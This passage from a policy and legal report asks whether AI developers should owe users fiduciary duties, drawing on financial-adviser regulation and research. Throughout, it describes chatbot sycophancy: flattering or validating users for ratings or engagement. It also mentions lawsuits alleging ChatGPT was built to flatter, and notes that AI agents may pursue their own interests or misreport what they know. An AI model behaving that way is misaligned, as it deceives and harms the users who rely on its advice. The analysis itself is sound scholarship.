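The SEC also has a stricter standard for disclosure than most chatbot laws. It considers disclosure inadequate if an adviser says it "may" have a conflict that already exists, or buries real conflicts in a long list of possible ones. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to ordinary clients, the adviser must eliminate it or reduce it until they can understand it. By this standard, a company whose own tests showed that its chatbot regularly sided with users who were wrong could not just warn users that the chatbot "may agree" with them.

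Informed consent protects clients less than it appears to. The SEC does not require advisers to check that each client has understood a disclosure, and a client can consent by continuing the relationship. Advisers cannot rely on consent if they know, or should know, that the client has not understood. In the die-roll experiments, however, most people understood the conflict and still took the worse option while the adviser watched. A rule that relied on consent alone would have treated those choices as valid.

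Rules also need enforcement. In 2026 FINRA was still finding firms that had failed to identify or address their conflicts of interest, and firms that had recommended risky products in amounts too large for the customer, according to its *Reg BI and Form CRS*.

### The retirement rule that never lasted

The US Department of Labor has tried twice to extend a fiduciary duty to more people who advise on retirement savings. This duty comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which imposes high standards of prudence and loyalty and exposes advisers to lawsuits.

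Since 1975, the Department of Labor has used a five-part test to decide who is a fiduciary under ERISA. A person must regularly give investment advice, and must have a mutual understanding with the client that the advice will be a primary basis for decisions and will reflect the particular needs of the retirement plan or saver. Much of the dispute is about the requirement that advice be regular. People leaving a job often ask whether to move their savings from the employer's plan to a personal account. This may be the largest financial decision they ever make, but a salesperson who advises on it only once does not meet the test, because the advice is not regular.

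The Obama administration replaced the 1975 five-part test in 2016, but a federal appeals court struck down the new rule in 2018 (Bloomberg Government, *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed*). The Biden administration issued another rule in 2024. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect, and vacated it in March 2026. On 18 March, the US Department of Labor (2026) removed the rule from the federal code, restored the five-part test and said it had no current plans for a new rule. The Department also withdrew its broader 2020 reading of the test, according to Groom Law Group's *DOL rolls back 2024 fiduciary rule*. A July update from the law firm Simpson Thacher, *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026), describes the same position, so the 1975 test applies in late 2026.

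Daniel Aronowitz, the Department's assistant secretary for employee benefits, argued that the 2024 rule would have imposed fiduciary duties on brokers and insurance agents who had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with their customers. The argument has some force, because a fiduciary duty makes less sense between a shop and its customer. But customers may not know which kind of relationship they are in, and a single piece of advice can do as much damage as repeated advice. Brokers who advise customers to move retirement savings into a brokerage account remain subject to Regulation Best Interest, and insurance agents who sell annuities must follow separate state standards.

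### Field studies of fiduciary duty

The 2016 rule did not survive, but the industry began preparing for it, so economists could still measure its effects. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), Egan, Ge and Tang studied the American market for variable annuities, which was worth more than $2 trillion. Variable annuities are retirement contracts, sold by insurers, that vary in value with a set of investments. Insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive annuities, so the broker's interest conflicted with the client's.

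Egan and colleagues estimated how sales responded to what each annuity paid the broker and what it cost the investor. Sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' financial interests as to investors'. They also found that sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52 per cent after the government proposed the fiduciary rule. Investors' purchases became more sensitive to cost, and insurers made more low-cost annuities available. Fewer people bought variable annuities, which could have harmed anyone who would have benefited from one, but Egan and colleagues estimate that investors were better off overall.

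The change in the mix of products makes it more likely that the rule was the cause, because a general loss of interest in annuities would have reduced sales of cheap and expensive ones alike. But the rule applied nationwide, so there was no unaffected state to compare with, and investors were already moving towards cheaper products throughout the decade. The study is also better evidence of how firms act when they expect a fiduciary duty than of how they act under one, because the courts soon struck down the rule.

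Courts in some American states hold brokers to a fiduciary duty, and courts in others do not. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) uses this difference to compare individual sales of deferred annuities, recorded by a large financial company, in counties on either side of state borders, where customers and local economies should be similar. Investment advisers, who owe a fiduciary duty in every state, provide a further check. If something else about a state improved the annuities people bought there, it should have affected the investment advisers' clients as well as the brokers'.

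Bhattacharya and colleagues found that the duty added 0.25 percentage points a year to the risk-adjusted returns on the annuities that brokers sold. This is half the difference in charges between the two funds in the worked example, and would be worth about $5,900 over 20 years to the client in that example. Part of the improvement could have come from firms leaving the market because compliance was expensive, rather than from better advice. The researchers modelled this possibility and concluded that it could not explain the results by itself, so the duty must also have restrained bad advice.

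This is the best causal evidence of the three, but the sales came from one company and one type of product. The records include only people who bought something, so they would omit anyone on the stricter side of the border who gave up on advice. States also did not adopt their rules at random, though the comparison with investment advisers makes this less of a worry.

An earlier study, *The Impact of the Broker-Dealer Fiduciary Standard on Financial Advice* (Finke and Langdon, 2012), is often cited as evidence that fiduciary duty makes little difference. Finke and Langdon sorted the states by how their courts treated brokers. They counted four with a clear fiduciary standard, 14 with none, and the rest in between. The number of brokers per household did not differ significantly between the groups. They also surveyed brokers in the strictest and the most lenient states. The two sets of brokers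 reported similar shares of low-income and wealthy clients, similar freedom to sell products that paid commission, and similar compliance costs.

These results suggest that a fiduciary duty would not drive brokers out of business or make them abandon poorer clients, as its opponents argue. They can't establish that the duty had no effect on what brokers recommended, because Finke and Langdon did not examine any recommendations. A less reassuring explanation is that brokers noticed no difference because the courts' standard rarely affected them. The later border comparison counts against this explanation, since annuity buyers got better products where the duty applied. The survey also relies on brokers' accounts of their own conduct, which may be inaccurate, and states with different laws may differ in other ways that the researchers did not measure.

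### Countries that banned commissions

A fiduciary duty lets advisers keep earning commission but limits how they may respond to that incentive. Britain went further with a reform called the Retail Distribution Review. From the end of 2012, it barred advisers from accepting commission from the providers of the investments they recommended to ordinary clients. Advisers had to agree a fee with the client instead. The reform also raised the qualifications advisers needed.

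An official review two years later reported that sales had fallen for products that had paid high commissions and grown for some that had paid little or nothing. One would expect this if commissions had been distorting advice. But Britain introduced the ban and the new qualifications together across the whole country, so nobody can separate their effects with confidence.

The main objection to a ban on commissions is that it makes advice too expensive for people with small savings. If an adviser needs to charge £1,500 to cover the work of advising one client, the fee is 0.3 per cent of savings for someone with £500,000 but 15 per cent for someone with £10,000, and few people would pay that much. Commissions had hidden the cost of advice and spread it across clients, so those who bought expensive products helped to pay for advice to those who bought little or nothing.

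There is evidence that this happened. The *Financial Advice Market Review* (2016), by the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reported that the share of advice firms asking for a minimum portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from about 13 per cent in 2013 to 32 per cent in 2015. Several large banks had also stopped advising most of their customers, though some had other reasons, including the cost of past misselling.

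The loss was not permanent for everyone. In its 2020 evaluation of the reforms, the FCA found that 8 per cent of British adults had received regulated financial advice in the previous year, up from 6 per cent in 2017. The increase makes it hard to argue that the ban destroyed the market, but it doesn't prove that the ban was harmless, because a 2015 change in the law had given people more freedom over their pensions and so more reason to seek advice. Most adults still made their decisions without an adviser, as most had before.

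The Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages, pensions and complex insurance in 2013, and on investment services for ordinary customers in 2014. The government's 2018 evaluation was broadly favourable. It concluded that the ban had made advisers less concerned with selling particular products, but some customers chose to buy without advice once they saw its price. The evidence again compares outcomes before and after the ban, without a similar group that was unaffected. The European Commission gave more weight to the risk that people would lose access to advice. In 2023 it considered a general ban for the whole EU but proposed one that covered only sales made without advice.

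Fees also create conflicts. An adviser who charges a percentage of the money under management earns less when a client uses savings to pay off a mortgage, even if that is the wisest choice. A ban on commissions removes the incentive to prefer one product over another, but advisers can still have a reason to favor investing over other uses of the money. Replacing a chatbot's advertising with subscriptions would likewise leave a conflict.

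### Advisers who go along with their clients

The evidence so far concerns advisers who steer clients towards something. *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012) investigated whether advisers correct clients who are already making a mistake. The researchers trained people to pose as clients and sent them on nearly 300 visits to financial advisers in the Boston area in 2008.

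Each visitor described an existing portfolio. Some had been chasing returns, buying whatever had recently done well. Some had put too much money into their own employer's shares, which is dangerous because they could lose their savings and their job in the same bad year. Others had a sensible mixture of low-cost index funds, which track the market. A comparison group held cash.

The advisers generally did not correct their clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced the ones that were profitable for the adviser. They encouraged clients to chase returns, which generates trades. They recommended actively managed funds, which charge higher fees, in about half of the visits, and index funds in only about 7.5 per cent. They told even clients who already had a diversified, low-cost portfolio to change it.

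Self-interest explains the advisers' selective agreement better than a wish to please does. Some of that agreement looks like sycophancy, because a client who believed in chasing last year's winners would leave the meeting more confident in a bad strategy. But the advisers tried to talk clients with index funds out of their portfolios, whereas a flatterer would have praised those clients too, and they deserved it. The advisers therefore more closely resemble a company that keeps its AI sycophantic because this is profitable than a chatbot that learned sycophancy from ratings.

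The study has limits as evidence about advice in general. It covered one city in a turbulent year, and each visitor met an adviser only once, when the adviser was still trying to win a customer. Advisers may become more candid with people they know. The visitors did not buy anything, so the researchers could not measure any resulting harm.

The legal standards only partly cover this behaviour, because a broker's duties apply only when there is a recommendation. If a broker explicitly tells a client to keep an investment, FINRA treats that as a recommendation, and the broker must have reasonable grounds for it. But if the broker looks at a returns-chasing portfolio and says nothing, the suitability rule does not apply. Under Regulation Best Interest, silence counts as a recommendation only if the broker has agreed to monitor the account. An investment adviser with a continuing duty to monitor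 would have to speak up.

A broker can generally rely on a client's answers about their finances and goals, unless there are signs that the answers are wrong or the client is confused. If a client asks for both complete safety and rapid growth, FINRA expects the firm to resolve the contradiction. The SEC describes a fiduciary as adopting the client's goals, but serving those goals sometimes requires contradicting the client's beliefs about how to reach them.

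### Advisers who believe their own advice

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) studied how advisers invest their own money. They used account records from large Canadian firms, covering more than 4,000 advisers and several hundred thousand of their clients. If advisers recommended expensive funds only for the commission, they should have avoided those funds themselves.

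With their own money, the advisers traded often, chased returns, held too few kinds of investment, and preferred expensive, actively managed funds, just as their clients did. After charges, their portfolios fell short of the market benchmarks by about 3 per cent a year, about the same as their clients' portfolios. That is roughly $1,500 in the first year on a $50,000 investment.

Linnainmaa and colleagues tested whether advisers held bad portfolios just so they could tell clients "I own this myself". They followed advisers who had left the industry, and so no longer had clients to persuade, and found that they kept investing in the same way. The simplest explanation is that most of them sincerely believed in what they sold. If so, a ban on commissions would not have corrected the advice, because the advisers would have recommended the same funds without commissions.

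These advisers worked for firms that sold mutual funds, and people who doubt the value of actively managed funds are less likely to take such a job or stay in it. A firm with a conflict of interest can therefore hire and promote people who believe in these funds, without asking anyone to lie. Removing the conflict would not change what its current staff believe, but it might change whom the firm recruits and what it teaches them.

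Sincere belief also cannot explain all bad advice. In the American annuity market, sales closely followed commissions and shifted when a fiduciary rule was on the way. The Boston advisers' errors also tended to be profitable for the advisers. Self-interest and honest error seem to coexist, in proportions that vary with the product and the seller.

Self-interested advice and honest but poor advice call for different legal duties. Suppose two advisers each recommend Fund A to a client with $50,000. The first wants the extra $1,000 she earns by recommending it. The second would earn the same from either fund, but is convinced that Fund A's managers can beat the market and has put her own savings into it. Both clients lose $12,100. A **duty of loyalty** addresses self-interest, so it covers the first adviser but not the second, who has put nobody's interests above the client's. A **duty of care**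 addresses honest but poor advice. The second adviser's sincerity doesn't satisfy this duty, because it requires her to have compared the two funds and to have grounds for thinking that Fund A was worth its extra cost.

It is hard to decide what counts as reasonable under a duty of care. If most of the profession believes in expensive funds, an adviser who recommends one can point to respectable colleagues who would have done the same. Regulators can respond by requiring particular steps. SEC staff say, for example, that an adviser must always consider cost and should compare alternatives before settling on a recommendation. An adviser who follows such steps could still reach a mistaken conclusion, but would find it harder to do so without seeing the evidence against it.

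Sycophancy can fall on either side of this line. A company that keeps its chatbot agreeable for profit resembles the first adviser, and a duty of loyalty would bear on its decision. If the agreement comes only from ratings, nobody has been disloyal, and the better complaint is that the chatbot endorsed the user's side of a quarrel without a reasonable basis.

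## Should AI developers owe users fiduciary duties?

Lawyers, doctors and investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty to the people they serve. Erickson (2026) writes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that this duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, so a chatbot could favour an advertiser without the user's knowledge. Several legal scholars and philosophers want to change this. Their argument began as one about the personal data that people give to online companies.

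### Information fiduciaries and their critics

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2015) defines an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties about information because of their relationship with the person who supplied it. Doctors and lawyers are the traditional examples. They encourage trust from clients who lack the skill to judge their work and cannot watch it closely. Balkin argues that many online companies are similar because they keep their operations secret, invite trust, and use data in ways that users cannot monitor. These companies' duties could be narrower than a doctor's and would depend on the kind of trust each business encourages.

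The best-known critics, Khan and Pozen, use Facebook as the test case in a summary of their essay *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argue that Facebook's directors already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first. Facebook also provides a communications network rather than professional judgement about each user's affairs. Clients of a traditional fiduciary understand the basic terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggested that over two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

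Khan and Pozen's broadest worry is that legislators who declared Facebook a fiduciary might believe they had solved the problem and abandon stronger reforms. They think many of the harms come from the company's business model and market dominance. Critics have also doubted that anyone could enforce such a duty on this scale. A client who suspects a lawyer of disloyalty can complain about a particular decision, but a platform's decisions affect millions of people slightly, and few of those people will ever learn how the platform made them.

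Some of these objections are weaker for chatbots. Chatbots give individual advice, and many users pay for it. The conflict with shareholders is also less serious than it sounds. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2020) disputes the claim that the proposal is incompatible with Delaware corporate law, which governs many large American companies. Directors may not break the law to increase profits, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders, as safety and tax laws already do. Many investment advisers belong to companies with shareholders and still owe their clients a fiduciary duty.

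Even under a legal duty, the company would still have a reason to do as little as possible. Evidence from annuity sales suggests that such duties can improve advice even when sellers still earn commission, but regulators and courts had decades of experience with those sellers. The political worry applies to chatbots as much as to Facebook, and legal arguments cannot settle it because it depends on what legislators would otherwise have done.

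### Agency law and AI loyalty

In 2020 Aguirre and colleagues proposed a standard of "AI loyalty". According to Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), their general principle is that AI agents should put users' interests ahead of other parties'. Kolt looks for more specific rules in agency law, which governs agents who act on behalf of a principal, the person who gives them instructions.

Under American common law, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Four prohibitions make this more concrete, and each has an obvious counterpart for an AI assistant that books a holiday:

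- Agents may not take a benefit for themselves from a deal they make for the principal. The assistant's operator could not secretly collect a commission from the hotel.
- They may not help the other side. The assistant could not tell the hotel how much the user was willing to pay.
- They may not compete with the principal. The operator could not buy the last cheap room and resell it to the user.
- They may not use the principal's property or confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. The operator could not use the user's travel plans to sell insurance.

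The law recognises only people, organisations and other bodies with legal capacity as agents, so a chatbot cannot itself owe fiduciary duties. Kolt also doubts that rewards and penalties, the usual ways of keeping agents loyal, will work on software, because they were designed for humans. Evidence that AI agents pursue their own interests is limited but growing. They can fail their users even without pursuing such interests, and profit-making companies develop the most advanced ones.

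Kolt suggests a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, adapted from Richards and Hartzog's work on privacy law. Under it, an AI agent would have to explain how its actions promoted the user's interests. This could help with sycophancy, since users cannot see how often a chatbot agrees with other people. But a model that has learned to please its users might give a pleasing explanation too, and Kolt notes that researchers still can't reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports this accurately. The presumption would be more useful if the company had to rebut it with test results.

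### An implied promise to the user

The philosopher Benjamin Lange makes the most detailed case for fiduciary duties in AI. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) starts from three features of the relationship between users and developers. Developers have discretion over matters that affect users' welfare, such as how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes in a crisis. Users are vulnerable because they cannot inspect the training or testing and can do little except change a few settings or leave. They also come to rely on the developer as they share personal information and adapt the assistant to their needs over weeks or months.

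Discretion over someone's welfare does not by itself create a fiduciary duty. Employers, for example, have a great deal of control over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. Lange also requires an undertaking, which is an express or implied commitment to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Developers make this commitment through design, because an assistant built for advice or companionship expresses concern for users and invites them to depend on it. Lange argues that a disclaimer in the terms of service would not cancel the commitment, because fiduciary duties typically depend on how a relationship works in practice.

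Much of the argument depends on treating a chatbot's apparent concern for users as a promise to put their interests first. A sceptic could reject this step, since a friendly shop assistant also seems concerned about customers and nobody infers such a promise. Lange offers three signs of a stronger commitment: what the system is for, how much personal disclosure it invites, and how long its developer expects people to use it. All three are weak for the shop assistant but strong for a general-purpose chatbot that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and a memory of their personal life. However, Lange treats fiduciary status as all or nothing, while these signs are matters of degree, and does not say exactly when the duties begin.

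Once they begin, there are four:

- **Loyalty.** The developer must not put its own interests, or a third party's, above the user's.
- **Care.** The developer must make competent and informed decisions. This includes looking for harms that users cannot see for themselves, such as a gradual loss of contact with reality.
- **Good faith.** The developer must use its power to change the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship and with what users can reasonably expect.
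- **Candour.** The developer must tell users the important facts they need to protect themselves, both at the start and when something changes.

The duties bind whoever controls the relevant decisions. If one company trains a model and another runs the service, they share the duties according to what each controls. Lange leaves open what happens when users run a model on their own computers.

A developer can breach the duty of loyalty without harming anyone. A trustee who invests a trust's money in a business from which she personally profits has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision free of that conflict. This would matter a great deal for sycophancy because harm to individual users is hard to prove. The effects of flattery in the three-week trial were too small to notice in one person, so a user could seldom prove that a chatbot had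 damaged a particular friendship. An investigator could more easily prove that the company had used return visits to decide how much its chatbot should agree with users. However, Lange proposes these duties as standards for how developers organise their work, and does not set out a right for individual users to sue.

### Benefit, satisfaction and engagement

Lange distinguishes three kinds of measurement that can influence how a developer trains an assistant. The table uses invented figures to show how a candid reply and a flattering reply to a user who has described a quarrel might score on each.

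| What the developer measures | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Duty at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit:** how well things turned out a month later, out of 10 | 7 | 5 | None breached |
| **Satisfaction:** the user's immediate rating, out of 10 | 7 | 8 | Care, and sometimes loyalty |
| **Engagement:** the chance that the user returns the next day | 60% | 70% | Loyalty |

A developer that trained on benefit would favour the candid reply, and Lange sees no conflict in this, since loyalty requires it. But benefit is slow and expensive to measure, while ratings are available at once and are higher for flattery here. Lange regards this mainly as a failure of competence, which falls under the duty of care.

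Training on user ratings can become a breach of loyalty later. Suppose the company learns from its own tests that users rate flattering replies two points too high. Correcting for this would lower the flattering reply's score from 8 to 6, and the candid reply would then score higher. If the company leaves the ratings uncorrected because it fears losing visits, it has put its own interest ahead of its users'. Training on return visits creates this conflict of interest from the beginning.

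A breach of the duty of care would be easier for a regulator to prove than disloyalty, because it would require only evidence of what the company knew or could have found out. To prove disloyalty, the regulator would have to establish why the company did not change a popular product, and a company can usually give a respectable reason for that.

### Eliminate, neutralise or stop

Lange takes a three-step rule for conflicts of interest from fiduciary doctrine. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict by preventing it from influencing decisions that affect users. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity that creates the conflict. Lange's rule, unlike the American rule for investment advisers, does not let developers keep a conflict by obtaining informed consent.

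A conflict of interest may be harder to neutralise in a chatbot than in a financial adviser. A firm can replace its advisers' commissions with a flat salary without affecting their knowledge of investments. If a developer has trained a model to bring users back, it may be unable to remove that tendency without affecting the model's advice. The same training that made the replies clear and helpful also made them agreeable, and Lange says current methods struggle to separate the two. Moving the staff who track engagement to another department would not change what the model had already learned.

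The contrast with finance is probably less sharp than Lange suggests. Most of the Canadian advisers seem to have believed in the expensive funds they sold, so their bias was also part of their judgement. And some AI developers could remove much of the conflict by not using return visits and subscription renewals to train models or decide which version to release. They would still want users to renew, as a private doctor wants patients to come back, but that wish would no longer directly shape the replies. The agreeableness that comes from ratings would remain and would need a different correction.

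It's also unclear how strict Lange means the rule to be. In one passage, the conflict itself breaches the duty whether or not users suffer, so any company that tunes its chatbot partly for retention would already be in breach. Elsewhere, Lange allows developers to consider profit as long as they don't put it above users' interests, which would let such a company continue if it could prove that users came first.

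### Is a chatbot only a tool?

Erickson thinks the most likely objection to fiduciary duties for AI is that nobody expects loyalty from tools such as a hammer, a stove or a car. Erickson replies that a chatbot differs from other tools because it advises people across many areas of life and imitates a personal relationship while doing so. Erickson also argues that the duty would bind the companies that design and operate the chatbot, so it does not matter whether software can be loyal.

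The second reply alone answers the objection. The first determines who would be covered, because Erickson derives the duty from human-like design that makes a system seem understanding or competent to advise. A company might then escape the duty by making its chatbot sound more mechanical, even if it agreed with users just as often. Lange's test would be harder to avoid this way, because it also depends on what the system is for and how much people confide in it.

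Erickson's proposal still relies partly on disclosure. A chatbot with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, avoid it or decline to answer. If a user asked about small-business loans, for example, a platform with funding from payday lenders would have to disclose that funding, perhaps at the top of the chatbot's message. Erickson suggests that such openness might strengthen trust in the long run.

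Experiments on human advisers give reasons to doubt that disclosure would protect users. Erickson compares the platform to a doctor who recommends a clinical trial and has a financial interest in the drug. When Sah, Loewenstein and Cain tested almost the same case, disclosure lowered trust but did not significantly change whether people would follow the advice. A disclosure in the chatbot's own message may also put more pressure on the user than a banner would.

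The trials with chatbots had more mixed results. A definite statement of purpose reduced the political chatbot's influence, so a statement that payday lenders fund the platform could help some borrowers. But labels achieved little in the bookshop experiment, and in the mortgage experiment disclosing a payment put some people off the cheaper loan. A chatbot that declined to recommend a loan would avoid both problems, but the user would still need advice.

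Erickson relies less on notices to address sycophancy. A fiduciary chatbot would sometimes challenge the user, and its developer could pursue engagement only when this did not conflict with the user's best interests. Lange argues that a warning at sign-up is not enough, because users forget it or make an exception for the conversation they are having. The assistant itself must therefore behave candidly. Lange's view of warnings is consistent with the weak results of those that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

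### What users ask for and what they would want on reflection

Suppose a user writes, "I missed my sister's wedding because of work. Tell me I did the right thing." An agreeable assistant complies. Its developer could argue that complying is loyal, and that an assistant that mentioned the sister's feelings would be serving someone else's idea of what is good for the user.

Agency law does not require such literal obedience. According to Kolt, an agent must infer "in a reasonable manner, what the principal desires to be done", and must sometimes ask. A user who asks "Was I wrong?" usually wants an opinion, so automatic agreement does not give them what they asked for. People may also choose flattery without realising it, as in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, and someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion has not consented to it.

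Other users know what they want. Someone who has just lost a parent, for example, may ask for comfort rather than a balanced assessment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between chatbots, many preferred the sycophantic one. These choices deserve some weight, but a system can also shape the preferences it satisfies. Lange warns that an assistant trained for engagement can gradually shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If a company has taught users to expect praise, their desire for more of it is poor evidence that the company has served them well.

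The alternative is to serve what users would want after calm, well-informed reflection. This explains why a good adviser sometimes says unwelcome things, but someone has to work out what users would want. The developer has a commercial reason to conclude that they would want whatever keeps them subscribed. Even without that motive, it might confuse its own values with theirs.

As with financial advice, it helps to separate people's goals from their beliefs about how to reach them. Suppose a user wants to leave a job and open a bakery. They have £20,000 in savings, spend £1,500 a month, and say the money will last two years. An obedient assistant would congratulate them, and a paternalistic one would try to talk them out of it. A loyal one could accept the goal and point out that the savings will last about 13 months. The user could then decide whether to go ahead based on the correct figure.

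Quarrels are harder, because people often have several goals at once. The user who missed the wedding may want to feel less guilty tonight and to be on good terms with their sister next year. Reassurance would serve the first goal, but the second might require an apology, so the assistant could ask which kind of help they want. Kolt describes proposals to train AI agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which should make them more likely to ask. Too many questions would be tiresome, but one seems worthwhile before the assistant takes sides in a family dispute.

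A request for comfort doesn't justify giving a false opinion. If a user is upset about missing a wedding, the assistant can say that it must have been painful, without judging whether they were right. If they ask for a judgment, it should tell them what it finds persuasive on each side. This respects the user's wish for support without letting the company treat every message as a request for praise.

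Another limit of a fiduciary duty is that it would be owed only to the user, while sycophancy that discourages users from repairing a relationship also harms the other person. Lawyers are supposed to take their client's side in court, but they should still tell the client in private if the case is weak. Most people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel need that kind of private advice, so a duty of loyalty need not mean taking their side. But if the user would be better off without the relationship, only some other rule could protect the other person.

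### Autonomy and paternalism

A duty to serve users' interests could make assistants overbearing. Erickson considers a user who asks which vape to buy. A strict fiduciary might refuse to answer because vaping is unhealthy, and many adults would resent that. Erickson answers that a fiduciary advises and does not act as a moral authority. The assistant could answer the question and mention the risks, and refuse only in extreme cases. Relevant considerations include how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. These are sensible, but two companies could apply them honestly and reach different answers.

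Lange's duty of good faith includes a protection against paternalism. In one example, a developer makes its assistant push back more often because it has decided that this would benefit users. It expects to lose engagement, announces the change in advance and explains its reasons. Lange still considers this a breach if the developer is only imposing its own view of how people should use the assistant. Users agreed to use one kind of assistant, and some had configured it themselves.

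That result is awkward for anyone who wants companies to make chatbots less sycophantic, because that also means making them push back more often. But in Lange's example the developer has no commercial conflict and no evidence of harm, whereas a company that removes flattery it had kept for engagement is ending its own breach of loyalty. A company that corrects a known bias in its ratings is also doing what the duty of care requires. The harder cases are those in which a company only suspects that its users would be better off with a more critical assistant. Lange recommends a stronger justification for such changes and, where possible, settings that let users choose.

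Many users might switch flattery back on if they could. It seems a company could allow this in good faith, provided that users understood the setting. But it could not satisfy the duty of loyalty by making flattery the default and hiding the alternative in a menu, because most people would then never make a choice.

The duty of care also reduces users' privacy, because a developer must observe conversations more closely to detect a harm that builds up over months. This gives the developer more power over the people it is trying to protect. Lange acknowledges this problem. A company may limit what it can see to protect privacy, but not merely to avoid learning about harms. Companies with either motive could use identical software, so anyone judging them would have to rely on records of why they chose it.

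### Free speech

In the United States, any legal duty about what a chatbot tells people may conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Balkin developed the idea of information fiduciaries partly to avoid this problem. Governments can require doctors and lawyers to keep their clients' secrets, and Balkin argues that governments can impose similar privacy duties on companies that invite similar trust. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, Balkin (2018) maintains that such duties, if properly designed, are consistent with constitutional guarantees of free speech.

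Khan and Pozen think this benefit is probably illusory, given the Supreme Court's recent record. Feld's *Information Fiduciaries Good Framework Bad Solution* describes how courts have already used the First Amendment to limit privacy laws. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a law that restricted the use of personal information for marketing but allowed other uses.

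Chatbot advice is a harder case than the one Balkin addressed, because a rule against flattery restricts the words that reach the user, whereas a rule against selling a user's secrets restricts what a company does with data. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection, although it left room for rules on professional conduct that incidentally affect speech.

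Lange's version of loyalty may better withstand a free-speech challenge, because it governs how the developer makes decisions rather than what the assistant says. A law that barred companies from training chatbots on subscription renewals would not favour any opinion or require any statement. New York's ban on outputs that flatter minors looks more vulnerable, because a court would have to examine the outputs to decide whether the operator had broken the law. A company could still argue that its training choices are editorial judgement, and courts might agree.

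### Bills and court cases

Legislators could create a fiduciary duty for chatbots without waiting for courts to extend the common law. Feld argues in LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* that this is the real value of Balkin's idea. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* lists dozens of state bills as of May 2026 but describes only one, North Carolina's SB 624, as imposing a duty of loyalty.

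A second North Carolina bill, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 963* (2026), shows how such a law might work. The bill, which went to a Senate committee in May, would forbid companies to design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. Companies whose chatbots offer companionship or emotional support would have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and put users' psychological well-being ahead of engagement. The general design rule does not mention motive, so it might cover sycophancy that comes only from ratings. A separate clause forbids influencing users "to achieve particular results" against their best interests. That clause fits a sponsored sales pitch better than flattery, because flattery pushes each user towards whatever they already think.

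The bill does not resolve the conflict between users' wishes and their interests. It defines best interests as those affected when a user entrusts a company with "data, labor, or attention", but does not explain how to judge them. It also requires identity disclosure at the start of every new interaction, when users would have to read a notice of up to 300 words saying that the chatbot is artificial and click to confirm that they understood. The trials of identity labels give little reason to expect this to protect users from bad advice.

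Lawsuits have so far relied mainly on older legal claims. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes a suit over the death of a ChatGPT user in which the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligent design, failure to warn and unfair competition. Another suit, over a man who killed his mother and himself, alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to flatter and validate users, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause that case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), but the ruling concerned its overlap with state court cases, not what OpenAI owed its users. In October, eight state attorneys general filed further suits against the company, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits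 Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

A business owner who used ChatGPT to prepare confidentiality agreements has sued OpenAI, claiming that the agreements were faulty. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* lists misrepresentation, breach of contract and consumer protection violations among the claims. A client with the same complaint about a human lawyer could also argue that the lawyer had broken a professional duty.

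Failure-to-warn claims depend on what a warning would have achieved. The plaintiffs in the case that McGuireWoods describes allege that adequate warnings would have made the user more sceptical, led to help from other people and prevented the death. The chatbot trials offer only modest support for the claim about scepticism, since warnings about sycophancy lowered trust only slightly. The trials also involved everyday disputes, so they cannot establish what a warning would have done for someone in a crisis. If courts hold companies liable only for failing to warn, the obvious response for companies is to add a warning and leave the chatbot as it is.

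## What a duty of care would require of an AI assistant

A duty of care applies to the advice itself, so a company could not satisfy it by adding a warning. For doctors, therapists and financial advisers, regulators and courts have turned this duty into requirements such as licensing, client questionnaires, record-keeping and supervision. Several of these would suit an AI assistant, but others assume a relationship that users rarely have with the company behind a chatbot.

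Suppose a user writes, "My brother told our parents I'd lost my job before I was ready to tell them. He has always undermined me. Should I cut him off?" An agreeable assistant might reply that the user deserves better and that ending contact is a healthy choice. It would be giving serious advice about a lifelong relationship based on three sentences.

### Licensing

Licensing keeps unqualified people out of a profession and lets the regulator bar members who do harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that many professional statutes attach duties to a registered natural person, and that an organisation can provide the regulated service only through that person. A chatbot's reply does not come through such a person. Regulators could instead license the product, by testing a model before a company offered it for a particular kind of advice and withdrawing approval if it later failed.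 But companies revise their models often, and each revision could make the last test out of date.

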